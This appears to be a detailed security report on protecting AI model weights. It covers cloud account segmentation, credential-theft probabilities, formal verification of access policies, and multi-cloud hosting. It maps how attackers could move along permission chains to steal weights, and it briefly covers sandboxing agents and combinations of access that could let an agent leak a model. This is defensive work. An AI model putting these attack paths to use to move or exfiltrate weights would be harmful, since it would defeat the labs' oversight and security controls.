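A simple map of access has a point for every identity and every copy of the weights. An arrow runs from one identity to another if the first can control the second, for example by assuming a role or editing a program. An arrow runs from an identity to a copy if the identity can read that copy. The blast radius of an identity is every copy that an attacker can reach from it by following arrows. Accounts affect the blast radius only by removing arrows, so they do not appear on the map.

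Finding the blast radius means following the arrows, as in the "tuning job" example, until they lead to nothing new. This is a task for software. *TAC* (2023), a paper on finding such paths in cloud permissions, uses 219 templates for how permissions can spread. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* describes a similar search in an AWS organization with 250 users, 45 roles and 180 buckets, about the size of the example lab.

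*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) mapped an organization with 197,631 machines. An attacker who took over one machine could act as anyone logged in to it, and then take over every machine that person administered. Of 1,000 machines chosen at random, 981 would each let an attacker reach more than 1,000 others.

The researchers' software looked for the arrows whose removal would help most, and they accepted only changes that would not stop people from doing their jobs. After ten rounds, the number fell from 981 to 41 without any new network zones. The first round brought it to 453, with nine changes to large groups' administrator rights and 69 to automated scripts. By comparison, a blanket rule that let each account log in to only one machine left it at 776.

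The data come from one Windows network in 2007, so the exact figures are weak evidence about cloud accounts today. But the dangerous permissions arose in ordinary ways. For instance, an administrator might let a large group manage a machine for a presentation because nobody had chosen the presenter yet, then forget to remove the permission.

### Four designs for the example lab

Suppose training, research, evaluation and inference each need a working copy of all three model families, which makes 12 copies. An attacker hijacks the program that evaluates model A and becomes an administrator of the account it runs in. The table shows what the attacker gains if no permissions cross between accounts.

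| Design | Accounts | Copies the attacker controls | Families the attacker can steal | Released models the attacker can alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 1 | 12 | A, B and C | A, B and C |
| Split by stage | 4 | 3 | A, B and C | None |
| Split by family | 3 | 4 | A | A |
| Split by both | 12 | 1 | A | None |

Splitting accounts by stage cuts the number of copies a thief can reach from 12 to three, but those three include one from each model family, so the thief can still steal every family. The split does limit who can alter, administer or re-share the other copies. An attacker in the evaluation account could not put an altered model on the inference servers or give outsiders access to the training bucket.

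Splitting accounts by model family limits the theft to one family instead of three, but the attacker can now alter model A at every stage, including the version that users talk to. A lab that worries about theft and tampering needs to split accounts by both family and stage.

A split by stage protects secrecy better if some stages do not need every model. For example, the example lab's inference account holds only released models. The lab otherwise divides its accounts mainly by stage. Its separate keys for each model family give only limited protection here, because an administrator of the evaluation account could take over the program that evaluates model B.

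A shared service can remove the protection gained by separating accounts by family. If the catalogue program described earlier could read all 12 copies, an attacker who took it over would get all three families under any of the four designs. The software builds account poses a similar risk, because a malicious package could spread from it to all 12 accounts as easily as to four.

The number of accounts is therefore a poor measure of safety. Dube (2026) argues in *How segmented is my network?* that companies have no simple measure of how divided a network is, and so cannot tell whether the added complexity is worthwhile. Dube proposes using the share of pairs in the network that may not communicate directly. If 12 accounts each connect only to a shared catalogue account, 12 of the 78 pairs can communicate directly, so the network is 85% segmented. With 200 accounts around the same catalogue,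 the figure rises to 99%, yet an attacker who controls the catalogue can still read every model. Dube notes that the measure does not account for attacks that spread in several steps.

### How many people can reach the weights

The tradeoff is different for a compromised researcher than for a compromised service. A service usually needs one model, and the lab knows in advance which one. A researcher may compare several model families and change projects every few months, so narrow permissions are harder to maintain. There are also many researchers, and a thief has to compromise only one of them.

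If each person has a yearly chance p of losing their credentials to a thief, and these thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft among n people is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses an invented value of 1% for p.

| People who can reach the weights | At least one theft in a year | At least two thefts in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200, all the researchers | 87% | 60% |
| 67, a third of them | 49% | 14% |
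| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 6, the weights team | 6% | 0.15% |

Suppose the lab divides its 200 researchers into three groups, each with access to one family. The chance that a thief reaches at least one family within a year is still 87%, because all 200 researchers still have access to one. But the chance of losing all three families within a year falls from 87% to about 12%. If 30 of the 200 need access to all three, that chance rises to about 32%.

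Real thefts are not independent, because a flaw in the login provider, a malicious package or a single convincing phishing campaign can expose many people at once. Giving fewer people access protects against separate thefts but does little against these shared failures. In the extreme case, where a single event with a 1% yearly chance exposes everyone, the yearly chance of theft is 1% whether 200 people have access or 20.

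Attackers choose their targets, so if only 20 people can reach the weights, a determined group may study those 20 more closely. If that raised the chance of a theft through each person from 1% to 3%, the chance of at least one theft would be 46% instead of 18%, which is still much lower than 87%.

### What two-party approval changes

Under two-party approval, a thief with one stolen identity also needs a second person's consent. If the thief has to steal that person's credentials too, the last column of the table applies. The 60% figure for 200 people still overstates the danger, because the thief needs both identities at the same time. If both thefts had to happen in the same week, the yearly chance would be about 4% for 200 people and 0.04% for 20.

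These figures assume that an honest approver never accepts a thief's request, which is optimistic if approvers see dozens of requests a day. They also assume independence, which fails if the attacker controls the login provider.

The benefit also depends on what requires approval. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it requires two-party authorization for access to model weights, as part of a set of controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes multi-party approval for grants of access to unreleased weights. If a grant lasts a week, a thief who steals the researcher's session on the second day needs no further approval. Requiring approval for every read would close this gap, but it would hardly be practical for 200 people who work with weights all day. Two-party approval therefore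 suits the example lab's weights account better than its research account.

### Accounts for teams, people, training runs and agents

Giving each team its own account helps if the teams need different models. A team that studies how refusals differ between models A, B and C would need all three, so its account would expose as much as a shared account holding those models.

**People.** If each of 200 researchers had a personal account, an attacker who became an administrator of one could not take the copies in the other 199. But an attacker who stole a researcher's login could still reach the same models as before. If each researcher kept one 2 TB model, the lab would also have 400 TB of weights to track and delete, compared with 6 TB for a single copy of each model family. The lab could instead keep one central copy and let every account read it, but this would restore the access between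 accounts that the division was meant to remove. AWS recommends personal or team "sandbox" accounts for experiments, provided they have no access to internal data, so they would suit work that does not need real weights.

**Training runs.** A large training run lasts for weeks and involves a known group of engineers, so giving it its own account can keep them away from other models' unfinished checkpoints. A lab that starts a few such runs a year could easily manage one account per run. However, AWS does not offer sharing of certain accelerator reservations to new accounts or those with little billing history, so the lab might have to reuse a few older accounts, clearing them and removing every old permission between runs.

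**Agents.** If each of the 200 researchers started ten agents a day, giving every agent its own account would require 2,000 new accounts daily. According to AWS, an organization can create only five accounts at a time and close at most 1,000 in 30 days. Closed accounts still count toward the organization's limit, which can go up to 50,000, until AWS permanently closes them. The example lab already gives each agent its own role, and adding an isolated machine for each would be more realistic than adding an account. OpenAI took a similar approach after the July incident. SecurityWeek reports that it now requires stronger sandboxes (restricted environments for running programs) for workloads that run model-written or other untrusted code.

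### What fine division costs

Dividing accelerators between accounts can leave some of them idle. Suppose the lab has 3,000 accelerators and gives 1,000 to each of three model families. In one week, model A's team could use 1,600, model B's 900 and model C's 400. One shared cluster could run all of this. With the accelerators divided, model A's team is short 600 while 700 sit unused in the other two accounts.

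All three providers now offer ways to reduce this waste. Since February 2026, AWS customers have been able to share reserved blocks of accelerators between accounts, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 capacity blocks for ML can be shared across multiple accounts* (2026). The account that owns a block cannot modify the machines that other accounts start in it, AWS says, so sharing need not give the owner a path to the weights. But accounts take capacity first-come, first-served, so a hijacked account could use up the whole block. Sharing is also unavailable for UltraServers, which join accelerators from several machines into one larger system.

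On Google Cloud, up to 100 projects can share a reservation, although Google Cloud's *Best practices for shared reservations* advises sharing each one with only a few. Azure has a preview feature for sharing reservations between subscriptions. Microsoft Azure's *Share a Capacity Reservation Group (Preview)* warns that having many subscriptions share with one another will be confusing and hard to manage.

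Quotas need similar attention, because a team may have access to reserved machines but lack the quota to start them. Microsoft's *Azure Quota Groups* describes a way to move unused quota between subscriptions, but only for computing resources and only for certain customers, including those with an enterprise agreement.

A lab could go further and put its most secret model in a separate AWS organization. AWS suggests this for governments that handle data at several classification levels, because account names, bills and activity logs are visible centrally within one organization. However, accounts in different organizations cannot share blocks of accelerators, so idle capacity would again be a problem.

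Tightening isolation later can also delay model development. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training new models for two weeks after the July incident to improve its safeguards, including the isolation of its test environments. The pause also gave OpenAI time to add monitoring, so the public figures do not show how much of the delay came from isolation.

### The case for many accounts

Nobody can secure a large shared account perfectly, and an intruder who becomes its administrator can reach everything inside. In the eight-minute attack, one badly protected function was enough to give the intruder that role. With smaller accounts, the same mistake exposes less, even if the lab hasn't found it.

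Separate accounts are also safer by default, because if an engineer forgets to grant a permission between them, a job fails and someone complains. In a shared account, an engineer who grants too broad a permission may never find out, because everything still works.

Research on networks also supports fine division. *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (2021) modelled a company's network before and after a very fine division and found 99% fewer attack paths afterwards. Defenders can watch a few paths much more closely than thousands, but thefts would not necessarily fall by 99%, because a thief needs only one path.

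Running many accounts is also less of a burden than it sounds. A lab can create accounts from a template, apply policies to whole groups of them and pool its accelerators, so the hundredth account may take little more work than the tenth.

### The case for few accounts

Weights are useful only when people and programs can read them, so a lab that divides its accounts must also connect those accounts. Four accounts allow 12 one-way trust relationships, and 12 accounts allow 132. Most of these will never exist, but someone has to check that they don't. Six people who look after four accounts can know every permission that crosses a boundary. Nobody can know this for 200 accounts, and if those accounts are created from a template with one overly powerful role, all of them will contain that role.

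Inconvenient boundaries also lead to workarounds. If a researcher has to wait two days for a checkpoint, a helpful colleague may put a copy in a bucket that everyone can read, or an administrator may grant the whole department access to save time. The boundary would then no longer protect that checkpoint. Even without workarounds, division slows legitimate work. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) describes a model of this trade-off, in which isolated zones hinder the spread of malware but communication between the zones adds overhead.

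Labs can achieve a lot by carefully revising existing permissions, without adding any new boundary. Dunagan and colleagues needed less than three hours to propose and review the changes in their study. Labs can also write more precise rules for their existing accounts. AWS (2026) doubled both the maximum length of a service control policy and the number that a customer can attach to one account or group. In its design principles, AWS advises customers to start small and avoid deep hierarchies.

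Dividing work into many accounts makes the most sense where an attacker is likely to take over a whole account and the work inside rarely needs anything from elsewhere. Inference servers are an example, since they face the internet and each one runs a known model. Fewer accounts are most suitable where people share models all day, as in research. A lab therefore doesn't need to divide all its work equally finely. Microsoft likewise advises against a rigid model for dividing subscriptions.

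### When another split helps

Before it adds an account, a lab can ask:

1. **Which identity will lose access to which model?** If nobody can name one, the split does not protect secrecy, although it may still protect against tampering.
2. **What will still reach both sides?** The usual candidates are shared services, administrators, keys, software packages and the login provider.
3. **How often will people need to cross the boundary?** If the answer is every day, they will probably end up with permanent permissions or extra copies.
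4. **Would removing one existing permission do as much?** That is usually cheaper and easier to reverse.
5. **Who will maintain the account?** An account without an owner collects forgotten permissions.

The next table applies these questions to the example lab. The verdicts are judgements that depend on how the lab works.

| Possible split | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Inference, by family | Worth doing. A hijacked server for model A never needs model B, and the accounts can share accelerators. |
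| Evaluation, with model servers apart from test machines | Worth doing. Risky test code would no longer run in an account that holds weights. |
| Research, by family | Worth doing if most researchers work on one family. |
| Training, by large run | Worth doing if the lab can give each run its own machines. |
| Research, by person | Not worth doing for weights, but useful for experiments without them. |
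| Any stage, by agent | Not practical. A role and a sandbox for each agent would do more. |

In the research account, the lab should pay most attention to the 30 people who need all three families. If each person's login has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that a thief steals at least one of these 30 logins is 26%. The chance of losing all three families could not fall below that, however finely the lab divided the other 170 researchers. Cutting the group to ten people, and moving the other 20 to a single family each, would lower the chance of losing all three families from about 32% to about 19%.

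## Proving that accounts are isolated

The example lab needs to know that the permissions between its accounts work as intended. An engineer can sign in as a researcher, try to read a checkpoint and confirm that AWS refuses, but that tests only one request. Nobody could test every request, because they vary by sender, the file requested, the network they come from and many other details. Automated reasoning tools translate the access policy into a logical formula, which they can use to prove claims about every possible request.

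### From a policy to a formula

AWS's tool for this is called Zelkova. As Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, explain, it describes each request with variables such as the identity p, the action a and the resource r. Each statement in a policy becomes a condition on those variables. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the statements that allow access, and D₁, D₂ and so on are those that deny it, the policy permits a request when this formula is true:

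(A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)

The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". The request must match at least one allow statement and no deny statement.

One policy in the paper lets everyone read a university course's files but forbids students to read the exam answers. The policy also lets a stranger read the answers, because a stranger is not a student. Its author presumably considered only students and teaching assistants.

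Zelkova passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or shows that none exist. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", where the theories are rules for handling things like text and numbers.) To prove that policy P permits nothing beyond policy Q, Zelkova in effect asks the solver for a request that satisfies

P ∧ ¬Q

Customers can write their requirement, Q, in AWS's ordinary policy language. Any request that policy P permits but Q does not is a counterexample. If none exists, Q permits everything that P permits.

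### A worked proof

Suppose the inference account keeps model B in a bucket that only the "inference server" role should read. The requirement is

Q = (a ≠ read) ∨ (p = inference server)

The first half accepts every action other than reading, so that the solver does not report unrelated permissions, such as permission to upload files.

The inference servers have their own private network, so an engineer writes a bucket policy that lets anyone on that network read the files. She uses a condition called StringEqualsIfExists, which checks the network's name only if the request includes one. Let N mean that the request includes a network name, and let n be that name. Her policy is

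P₁ = (a = read) ∧ (r is in the bucket) ∧ (N → n = inference network)

The arrow means "if N is true, then n must be the inference network". If N is false, the condition is met automatically. When asked for a request that satisfies P₁ but not Q, the solver could return this one:

| Variable | Value |
|---|---|
| p | a stranger |
| a | read |
| r | the first file of model B |
| N | false |

AWS adds the network name only to requests that arrive through a private connection, so ordinary internet requests don't have one. The engineer has made model B public, unless the account separately blocks public access.

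She replaces the condition with StringEquals, which requires a network name:

P₂ = (a = read) ∧ (r is in the bucket) ∧ N ∧ (n = inference network)

The solver now returns a request in which p is a monitoring program on the same network. That program could read model B too. So she adds the role itself to the policy:

P₃ = P₂ ∧ (p = inference server)

A request that satisfied P₃ but not Q would have to come from the inference server and also not come from it. No such request exists, which completes the proof.

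A policy that permitted nothing would pass this test too. The lab should therefore also prove that P₃ still lets the inference server read the files from its own network.

In 2018, Zelkova reported only whether a policy passed, but Backes and colleagues planned to show customers a counterexample when one failed. AWS's policy editor now highlights the statement that grants new access, according to its *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*.

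### Combining the policies of two accounts

The proof for P₃ covers only the bucket's policy. Within one account, an identity's own policy can be enough to grant access, so an operator in the inference account might still be able to read model B. A full proof has to combine all the policies that apply.

Running Zelkova on each policy and combining the answers does not work. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a role called Ace in account 111 and a bucket in account 222. The bucket's policy allows account 111, and Ace's own policy allows Ace to read the bucket. AWS permits the read because Ace's policy delegates the account's access to Ace. But Zelkova would find no permission for Ace in the bucket's policy, which mentions only the account.

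The researchers' tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, checks the bucket's policy twice, once with Ace as the requester and once with the whole account. If I stands for Ace's own policy and B for the bucket's, AWS permits the read when

I(Ace) ∧ (B(Ace) ∨ B(111))

is true and neither policy explicitly denies it.

Barnett and colleagues compared their model with the code AWS uses to decide requests. The two agreed in all of about 1,500 test cases, which covered the possible combinations of policy types and outcomes. They also wrote a program that followed AWS's public documentation. It missed two unusual situations, so AWS changed the documentation. A customer who had carefully followed the old version could have misjudged who had access.

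These checks are fast. Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds, and in 2018 AWS ran it from a few million to tens of millions of times a day. The newer tool took 182 milliseconds for a typical question and answered 99% within 349 milliseconds. It handles about two million requests a week.

Some policies with complicated wildcards could take far longer. Zelkova runs several solvers at once and uses the first answer, but it returns "unknown" if they run out of time. A lab should treat "unknown" as a failure. Neither paper reports how many dangerous policies its tool found in customers' accounts, so it is unclear how many leaks the tools have prevented.

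### What AWS customers can check

AWS offers these proofs to customers through IAM Access Analyzer, which answers three main questions.

**Who outside can get in?** The customer chooses a "zone of trust", either one account or the whole organization, and IAM Access Analyzer reports supported resources that someone outside the zone can use. The customer doesn't have to write a requirement, because the analyzer produces a short list of who has access. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes the method. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the analyzer reports access when it cannot fully decide whether that access is allowed, which makes a clean result more trustworthy. But it doesn't report access by AWS's own services, so it would miss a bucket policy that let such a service read weights without the conditions that prevent confused deputies.

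**Who inside the organization has access?** Since June 2025, AWS customers have also been able to select important resources and see every user and role in the organization that can reach them. AWS (2025) says this analysis runs daily and combines the policies on identities, resources and the organization. The example lab could select the buckets in its weights account and investigate any listed user or role that should not have access under its layout.

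The analysis does not work for organizations with more than 70,000 users and roles. If the example lab created 2,000 agent roles a day and never deleted them, it would pass that limit after about 35 days.

Internal analysis covers buckets and some databases, but AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access* lists encryption keys and role trust policies only under external analysis. The lab could work around this by making the keys account its own zone of trust, so that if a policy let another of the lab's accounts use a key, that would count as external access. But if a key's policy allowed the whole research account, the analyzer would not show which researchers could use the key. A very strict key policy can also stop the analyzer from reading it, and the analyzer then reports an error.

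**Does this change add access?** A customer can compare a proposed policy with the current one, or with a reference policy that serves as Q. The check returns "pass" or "fail", and AWS publishes sample reference policies for it. AWS also shows how to run the check automatically whenever a developer proposes a change.

Checking a policy change before it takes effect is much safer for weights than checking it afterward. AWS says the external analyzer takes up to about 30 minutes to examine a changed policy, and up to 24 hours if only a resource control policy has changed. An attacker who opened a bucket to an outside account could copy a full model in that time.

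A customer with unusual requirements can build its own tool. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes one that the software company Stedi built on Z3, a free solver from Microsoft. Stedi uses it to prove that employees' identities cannot reach customers' data. A lab could use a similar tool to prove that researchers cannot use the keys for finished checkpoints.

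### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud and Azure mainly help customers list permissions or simulate requests, and neither appears to offer a way to prove general claims about its access policies. Google Cloud's Policy Analyzer lists the identities that have access to a resource, including those that inherit it from a folder. It analyzes only allow policies, so the list can include people whom a deny policy or a principal access boundary would block. Policy Simulator replays recent requests under a proposed policy to show which results would change. The replay will not show that a forgotten service account can read a checkpoint if nobody has used the account to try.

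The Azure portal shows which roles an identity has on a resource, and a customer can export the full list of role assignments. Backes and colleagues cite SecGuru, a tool in which Microsoft researchers used a solver to compare network rules, but those rules are separate from Azure's role assignments.

| Tool | What it answers | Method |
|---|---|---|
| AWS external analysis | Who outside the zone of trust can use a resource? | Proof |
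| AWS internal analysis | Which users and roles in the organization can use it? | Proof |
| AWS new-access check | Does a new policy allow anything that the old one did not? | Proof |
| Google Cloud Policy Analyzer | Which identities have access through allow policies? | List |
| Google Cloud Policy Simulator | Which recent requests would a change affect? | Simulation |
| Azure access check | Which roles does an identity have on a resource? | List |

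A list can be nearly as useful as a proof when permissions have no conditions, because the reader can see exactly who has access. Proofs are most valuable for policies with wildcards, exceptions and conditions like the engineer's, which even a careful reader can misread.

### Following a chain of roles

The tools above mostly check a single step of access. In the "tuning job" example, a solver could correctly prove that no researcher has permission to read the weights account, even though researchers can reach the weights through the job's script. AWS's internal analysis would list "tuning job" as a reader of the bucket, but someone would still have to find out who controls that job.

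To find the whole path, a lab can ask a solver about every pair of identities, put the answers on an access map like the one described earlier, and search the map. With 300 identities there are 89,700 ordered pairs. At one question per pair and 182 milliseconds per question, the solver would take about four and a half hours, or under three minutes with 100 questions running at once. Searching the map is quick. It is harder to identify every way one identity can control another, and missing a single type of link can hide a path.

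Several tools search for such chains. Principal Mapper, an open-source program from the security company NCC Group, maps which AWS identities can act as which others. Google Cloud's Policy Analyzer has an option to include people who can impersonate a service account that has access. *TAC* and *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* describe similar research tools. If these tools find no chain, that is weaker evidence than a solver's proof, because the result depends on how complete the map is.

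Some links are also outside the cloud's permissions. If researchers edit the "tuning job" script on a code-hosting site, AWS's policies do not show who can change it, so the lab itself would have to add that link to the map.

In December 2026, AWS applied a related idea to AI agents with Greenlight, a service now in preview. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Greenlight checks the rules that govern an agent's use of tools. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that it looks for combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action. Suppose one of the example lab's agents may both read model C and upload files to an outside website. Each permission might be reasonable for some task, but together they let the agent leak the model.

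An analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) says that Greenlight considers every order in which an agent could use its tools, and that a rule can depend on what the agent has already done. The lab could forbid uploads after an agent has read any weights. But the analysis assumes that tools accurately report what they did, and it covers only the gateway that the customer specifies, so the agent might be able to reach another one.

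### What a proof leaves out

A proof about permissions does not establish who is using them. The intruder at CircleCI used the session of an engineer who was allowed to create production tokens. A proof that only authorised engineers could create those tokens would have been correct but would not have prevented the theft. An attacker who controls the login provider can also add a new user to the weights team's group without changing any AWS policy.

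The proof also doesn't cover faults in applications. The third version of the engineer's policy lets only the inference server read model B, but an attacker who hijacks that server can read it too. A flaw in the cloud provider's own software could let in requests that the policies forbid, as the Entra flaw of 2025 did. Barnett and colleagues' tests make a mismatch between their model and AWS's decisions less likely, but the tests don't cover the systems that verify identities.

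Network connections between machines need separate checks. *Reachability Analysis for AWS Based Networks* (Backes et al.) describes Tiros, another AWS tool, which uses logic to analyse these connections. A lab that used both tools would still have two separate proofs, and an attacker might combine a network connection with a cloud permission in a way that neither proof covers.

A proof about AWS also covers only AWS. If a role in the weights account trusts a program on Google Cloud, AWS's policies can show that the program has access, but not who can take over the program.

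Finally, the requirement may be wrong. The example lab could prove that nobody outside its organization can read the weights even if all 200 researchers had access. The word "public" also needs a careful definition. AWS treats a policy as public if it grants access beyond a limited set of trusted entities, but *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (D'Antoni, 2024) explains that counting every internet address as a separate entity can give misleading results.

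The lab can catch some of these mistakes by having someone other than the policy's author write the requirement, then testing it on deliberately wrong policies. If a policy that lets a researcher read every finished checkpoint passes the check, the lab needs to rewrite the requirement.

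## Labs that use several cloud providers

A proof about AWS permissions doesn't cover copies of a lab's weights on Google Cloud, Azure or clusters rented from smaller companies. Anthropic runs its models on all of these as well as AWS, so a thief could look for its weights in several companies' data centres.

### Who hosts the weights

Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. It calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner, and sells Claude through AWS, Google Cloud and Azure as well as directly. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to pay at least about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft, even if it leaves some capacity unused.

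Anthropic also rents computing from companies outside the big three cloud providers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029. Converge Digest, a trade publication, names CoreWeave and Fluidstack as providers. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts a commitment to Akamai at about $11.6 billion. Anthropic will also lease capacity in data centres that its partners run, under a plan called Anthropic Direct. It does not appear to have published which of these sites hold full copies of its weights.

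OpenAI announced a $38 billion agreement with AWS in November 2025, although Microsoft had long been its main provider. Google trains and serves its Gemini models on its own infrastructure, so it does not have to account for an outside cloud provider.

### Why one layout does not fit every cloud

Suppose the example lab has run on AWS until now and copies its nine working accounts to Google Cloud and Azure. It would have 27 accounts, arranged the same way on each provider, but the boundaries between accounts would not be equally strong on all three.

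Keeping the keys in a separate account would add little protection on Google Cloud and Azure unless the lab encrypted checkpoints before uploading them. One careless permission grant on a folder or management group could also give access to several accounts at once.

The lab also has to write its organization-wide rules separately for each provider. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, an assessment of its models' dangers, lists a control, enforced by the clouds' own policy systems, that stops anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. A lab that uses three clouds needs three versions of such a rule, and an engineer who adds an exception to one may forget to update the others.

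Software for Trainium, TPUs and GPUs may need the same weights arranged or rounded differently. If so, Model B's signed manifest would have to list a separate set of files for each kind of chip, and the evaluation team would have to test each version.

### Rented clusters

Smaller providers often rent out a cluster as a single unit, with one group of administrators, a shared disk and a scheduler. Some offer neither a hierarchy of accounts nor policies that the cluster's administrator cannot change. In that case the lab should treat the cluster as one account and assume that an intruder who becomes its administrator can read every model there.

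The missing accounts can stay in the lab's main cloud. The lab could:

- encrypt each model before sending it, and send only the models that the cluster needs
- keep the master keys in the main cloud, and let the cluster's jobs obtain data keys for those models through workload identity federation
- send the cluster's logs to the main log archive as they are written
- block outbound traffic except to a short list of addresses.

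Anthropic has taken the last of these steps and now blocks all outbound traffic by default on its own computing clusters, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This control is useful because it does not depend on a provider's account system. These steps offer little protection against the rental company's own staff, who may control the network and the machines' firmware. The second intrusion at Fireworks AI in October 2026 came through an outside provider of this kind.

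A lab can also lose rented capacity at short notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either side can end the SpaceX arrangement on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other. A lab that leaves a site must leave no readable weights on the provider's disks. If the site had its own master key, the lab can destroy it, but this doesn't affect data keys or readable copies that someone has already saved.

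### Three ways to divide weights between clouds

| | Home cloud, with inference copies elsewhere | Equal copies on each cloud | One model family per cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Outside clouds have no identities that the home cloud trusts | Administrators and training jobs on every cloud | Separate staff and logins for each cloud, if the lab can afford them |
| **Keys** | Master copies use keys at home; each outside cloud has keys for its released models | A full set on every cloud | Each family's keys stay on its own cloud |
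| **Logs** | Every cloud sends copies home | Each cloud keeps its own, with copies in one place for searching | Each cloud keeps its own; investigators need access to all three |
| **What reaches more than one provider** | A delivery program that can write to the outside clouds | A program that copies in every direction | Ideally nothing except the log search |

With a home cloud, the lab delivers models in one direction. The copying service in its AWS layout works only within AWS, so delivering a model to Google Cloud requires a program with credentials for both clouds. If the lab encrypts the files first, this program can copy them but can't read their contents. The inference servers on Google Cloud then obtain the data key separately.

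Keeping equal copies of the weights on every cloud suits a lab that trains on all of them, because its engineers need recent checkpoints wherever they work. But exchanging checkpoints among three clouds requires six one-way trust relationships, while delivering them from one home cloud to the other two requires only two. An intruder can also target whichever of the three clouds is least secure.

Assigning each model family to one cloud does the most to limit a theft. It is expensive, because model A's team cannot use idle accelerators on model B's cloud and customers can buy each model from only one provider. The 30 researchers who need all three families would still have logins on every cloud.

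Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the yearly chances that a thief gains control of everything the lab keeps with each provider. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

The next table uses invented values of 1% for the home cloud, 1% for the second and 3% for the third.

| Design | Thief gets an unreleased model | Thief gets the unreleased models of all three families |
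|---|---|---|
| Home cloud | 1% | 1% |
| Equal copies | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| One family per cloud | 4.9% | 0.0003% |

Under the home-cloud design, the chance of losing a released model is still 4.9%, because all three clouds hold copies. A lab that mainly wants to protect unreleased work should therefore keep it on its best-defended cloud. Spreading the model families across clouds makes sense if losing all of them would be far worse than losing one.

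Anthropic seems to combine these designs. It calls AWS its primary training and cloud provider "for mission-critical workloads", which resembles a home cloud, but it also trains on Google's chips. Its February report lists the main Claude models on all three clouds, but lists Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, only on AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds.

### Tools that reach every cloud

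The 0.0003% figure assumes that nothing connects the three clouds, but a lab usually wants one tool that can start jobs wherever accelerators are free. Forlini describes an "orchestration layer" at Anthropic that assigns workloads to chips across its providers. Anthropic has not published this system's permissions, so the following risk applies to such tools in general.

A scheduler may have no permission to read weights, but it can start jobs under roles that do. An intruder who controls it can therefore start a job on each cloud that reads a model and sends it out. In the notation used for the "tuning job" path, the files that the scheduler can reach are

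R(scheduler) = R(jobs on AWS) ∪ R(jobs on Google Cloud) ∪ R(jobs on Azure)

If an intruder has a 1% yearly chance of taking over the scheduler, the chance of losing all three families rises from 0.0003% to about 1%, and the lab loses almost all the benefit of separating them.

Tools that build infrastructure from text files pose a similar risk. In plans it first published in 2024 and described as non-binding, Anthropic (2026) said it would define all new production infrastructure in code and have its security team review changes. Review makes a mistake or a malicious change easier to catch. But the program that applies the code needs powerful rights in every account it manages, so a program that manages three clouds has those rights on all three.

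The example lab could instead run a separate deployment program on each cloud. The central scheduler would put requests in a queue, and the local program would accept only approved job types and refuse any job that reads finished checkpoints. None of these tools would have access to the weights and keys accounts. The lab would also need separate code reviewers for each local program, because otherwise one reviewer's stolen login could again affect every cloud.

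### Habryka's argument about cloud providers

All these designs protect the lab against attackers using its stolen identities, but the cloud provider's staff still run the underlying machines. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its own rules.

The rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. For its more capable models, the policy required a set of protections called the ASL-3 Security Standard. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasons as follows:

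1. The standard promises strong protection against several groups, including "corporate espionage teams". Such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft are not exempt.
2. Anthropic sends weights covered by the standard to many ordinary data centres that these companies run. Habryka infers this from the many cloud regions where customers can use Claude.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies backed a theft, its team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
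4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic is therefore probably not meeting its commitment.

The argument rests on a more general claim that a lab's weights are at most as secure as its computing providers. Habryka did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless. His main complaint was that it did not match the commitments in its policy. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would decide within a year that an attempt was worth the risk.

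Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments and had made no exception for clouds. He would not discuss particular partners. His reply addresses the charge that protection is weaker in the cloud, but it does not establish that the protections would stop a provider's executive. Clinton later told Habryka that a May 14, 2025 update, which excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard, addressed the concern.

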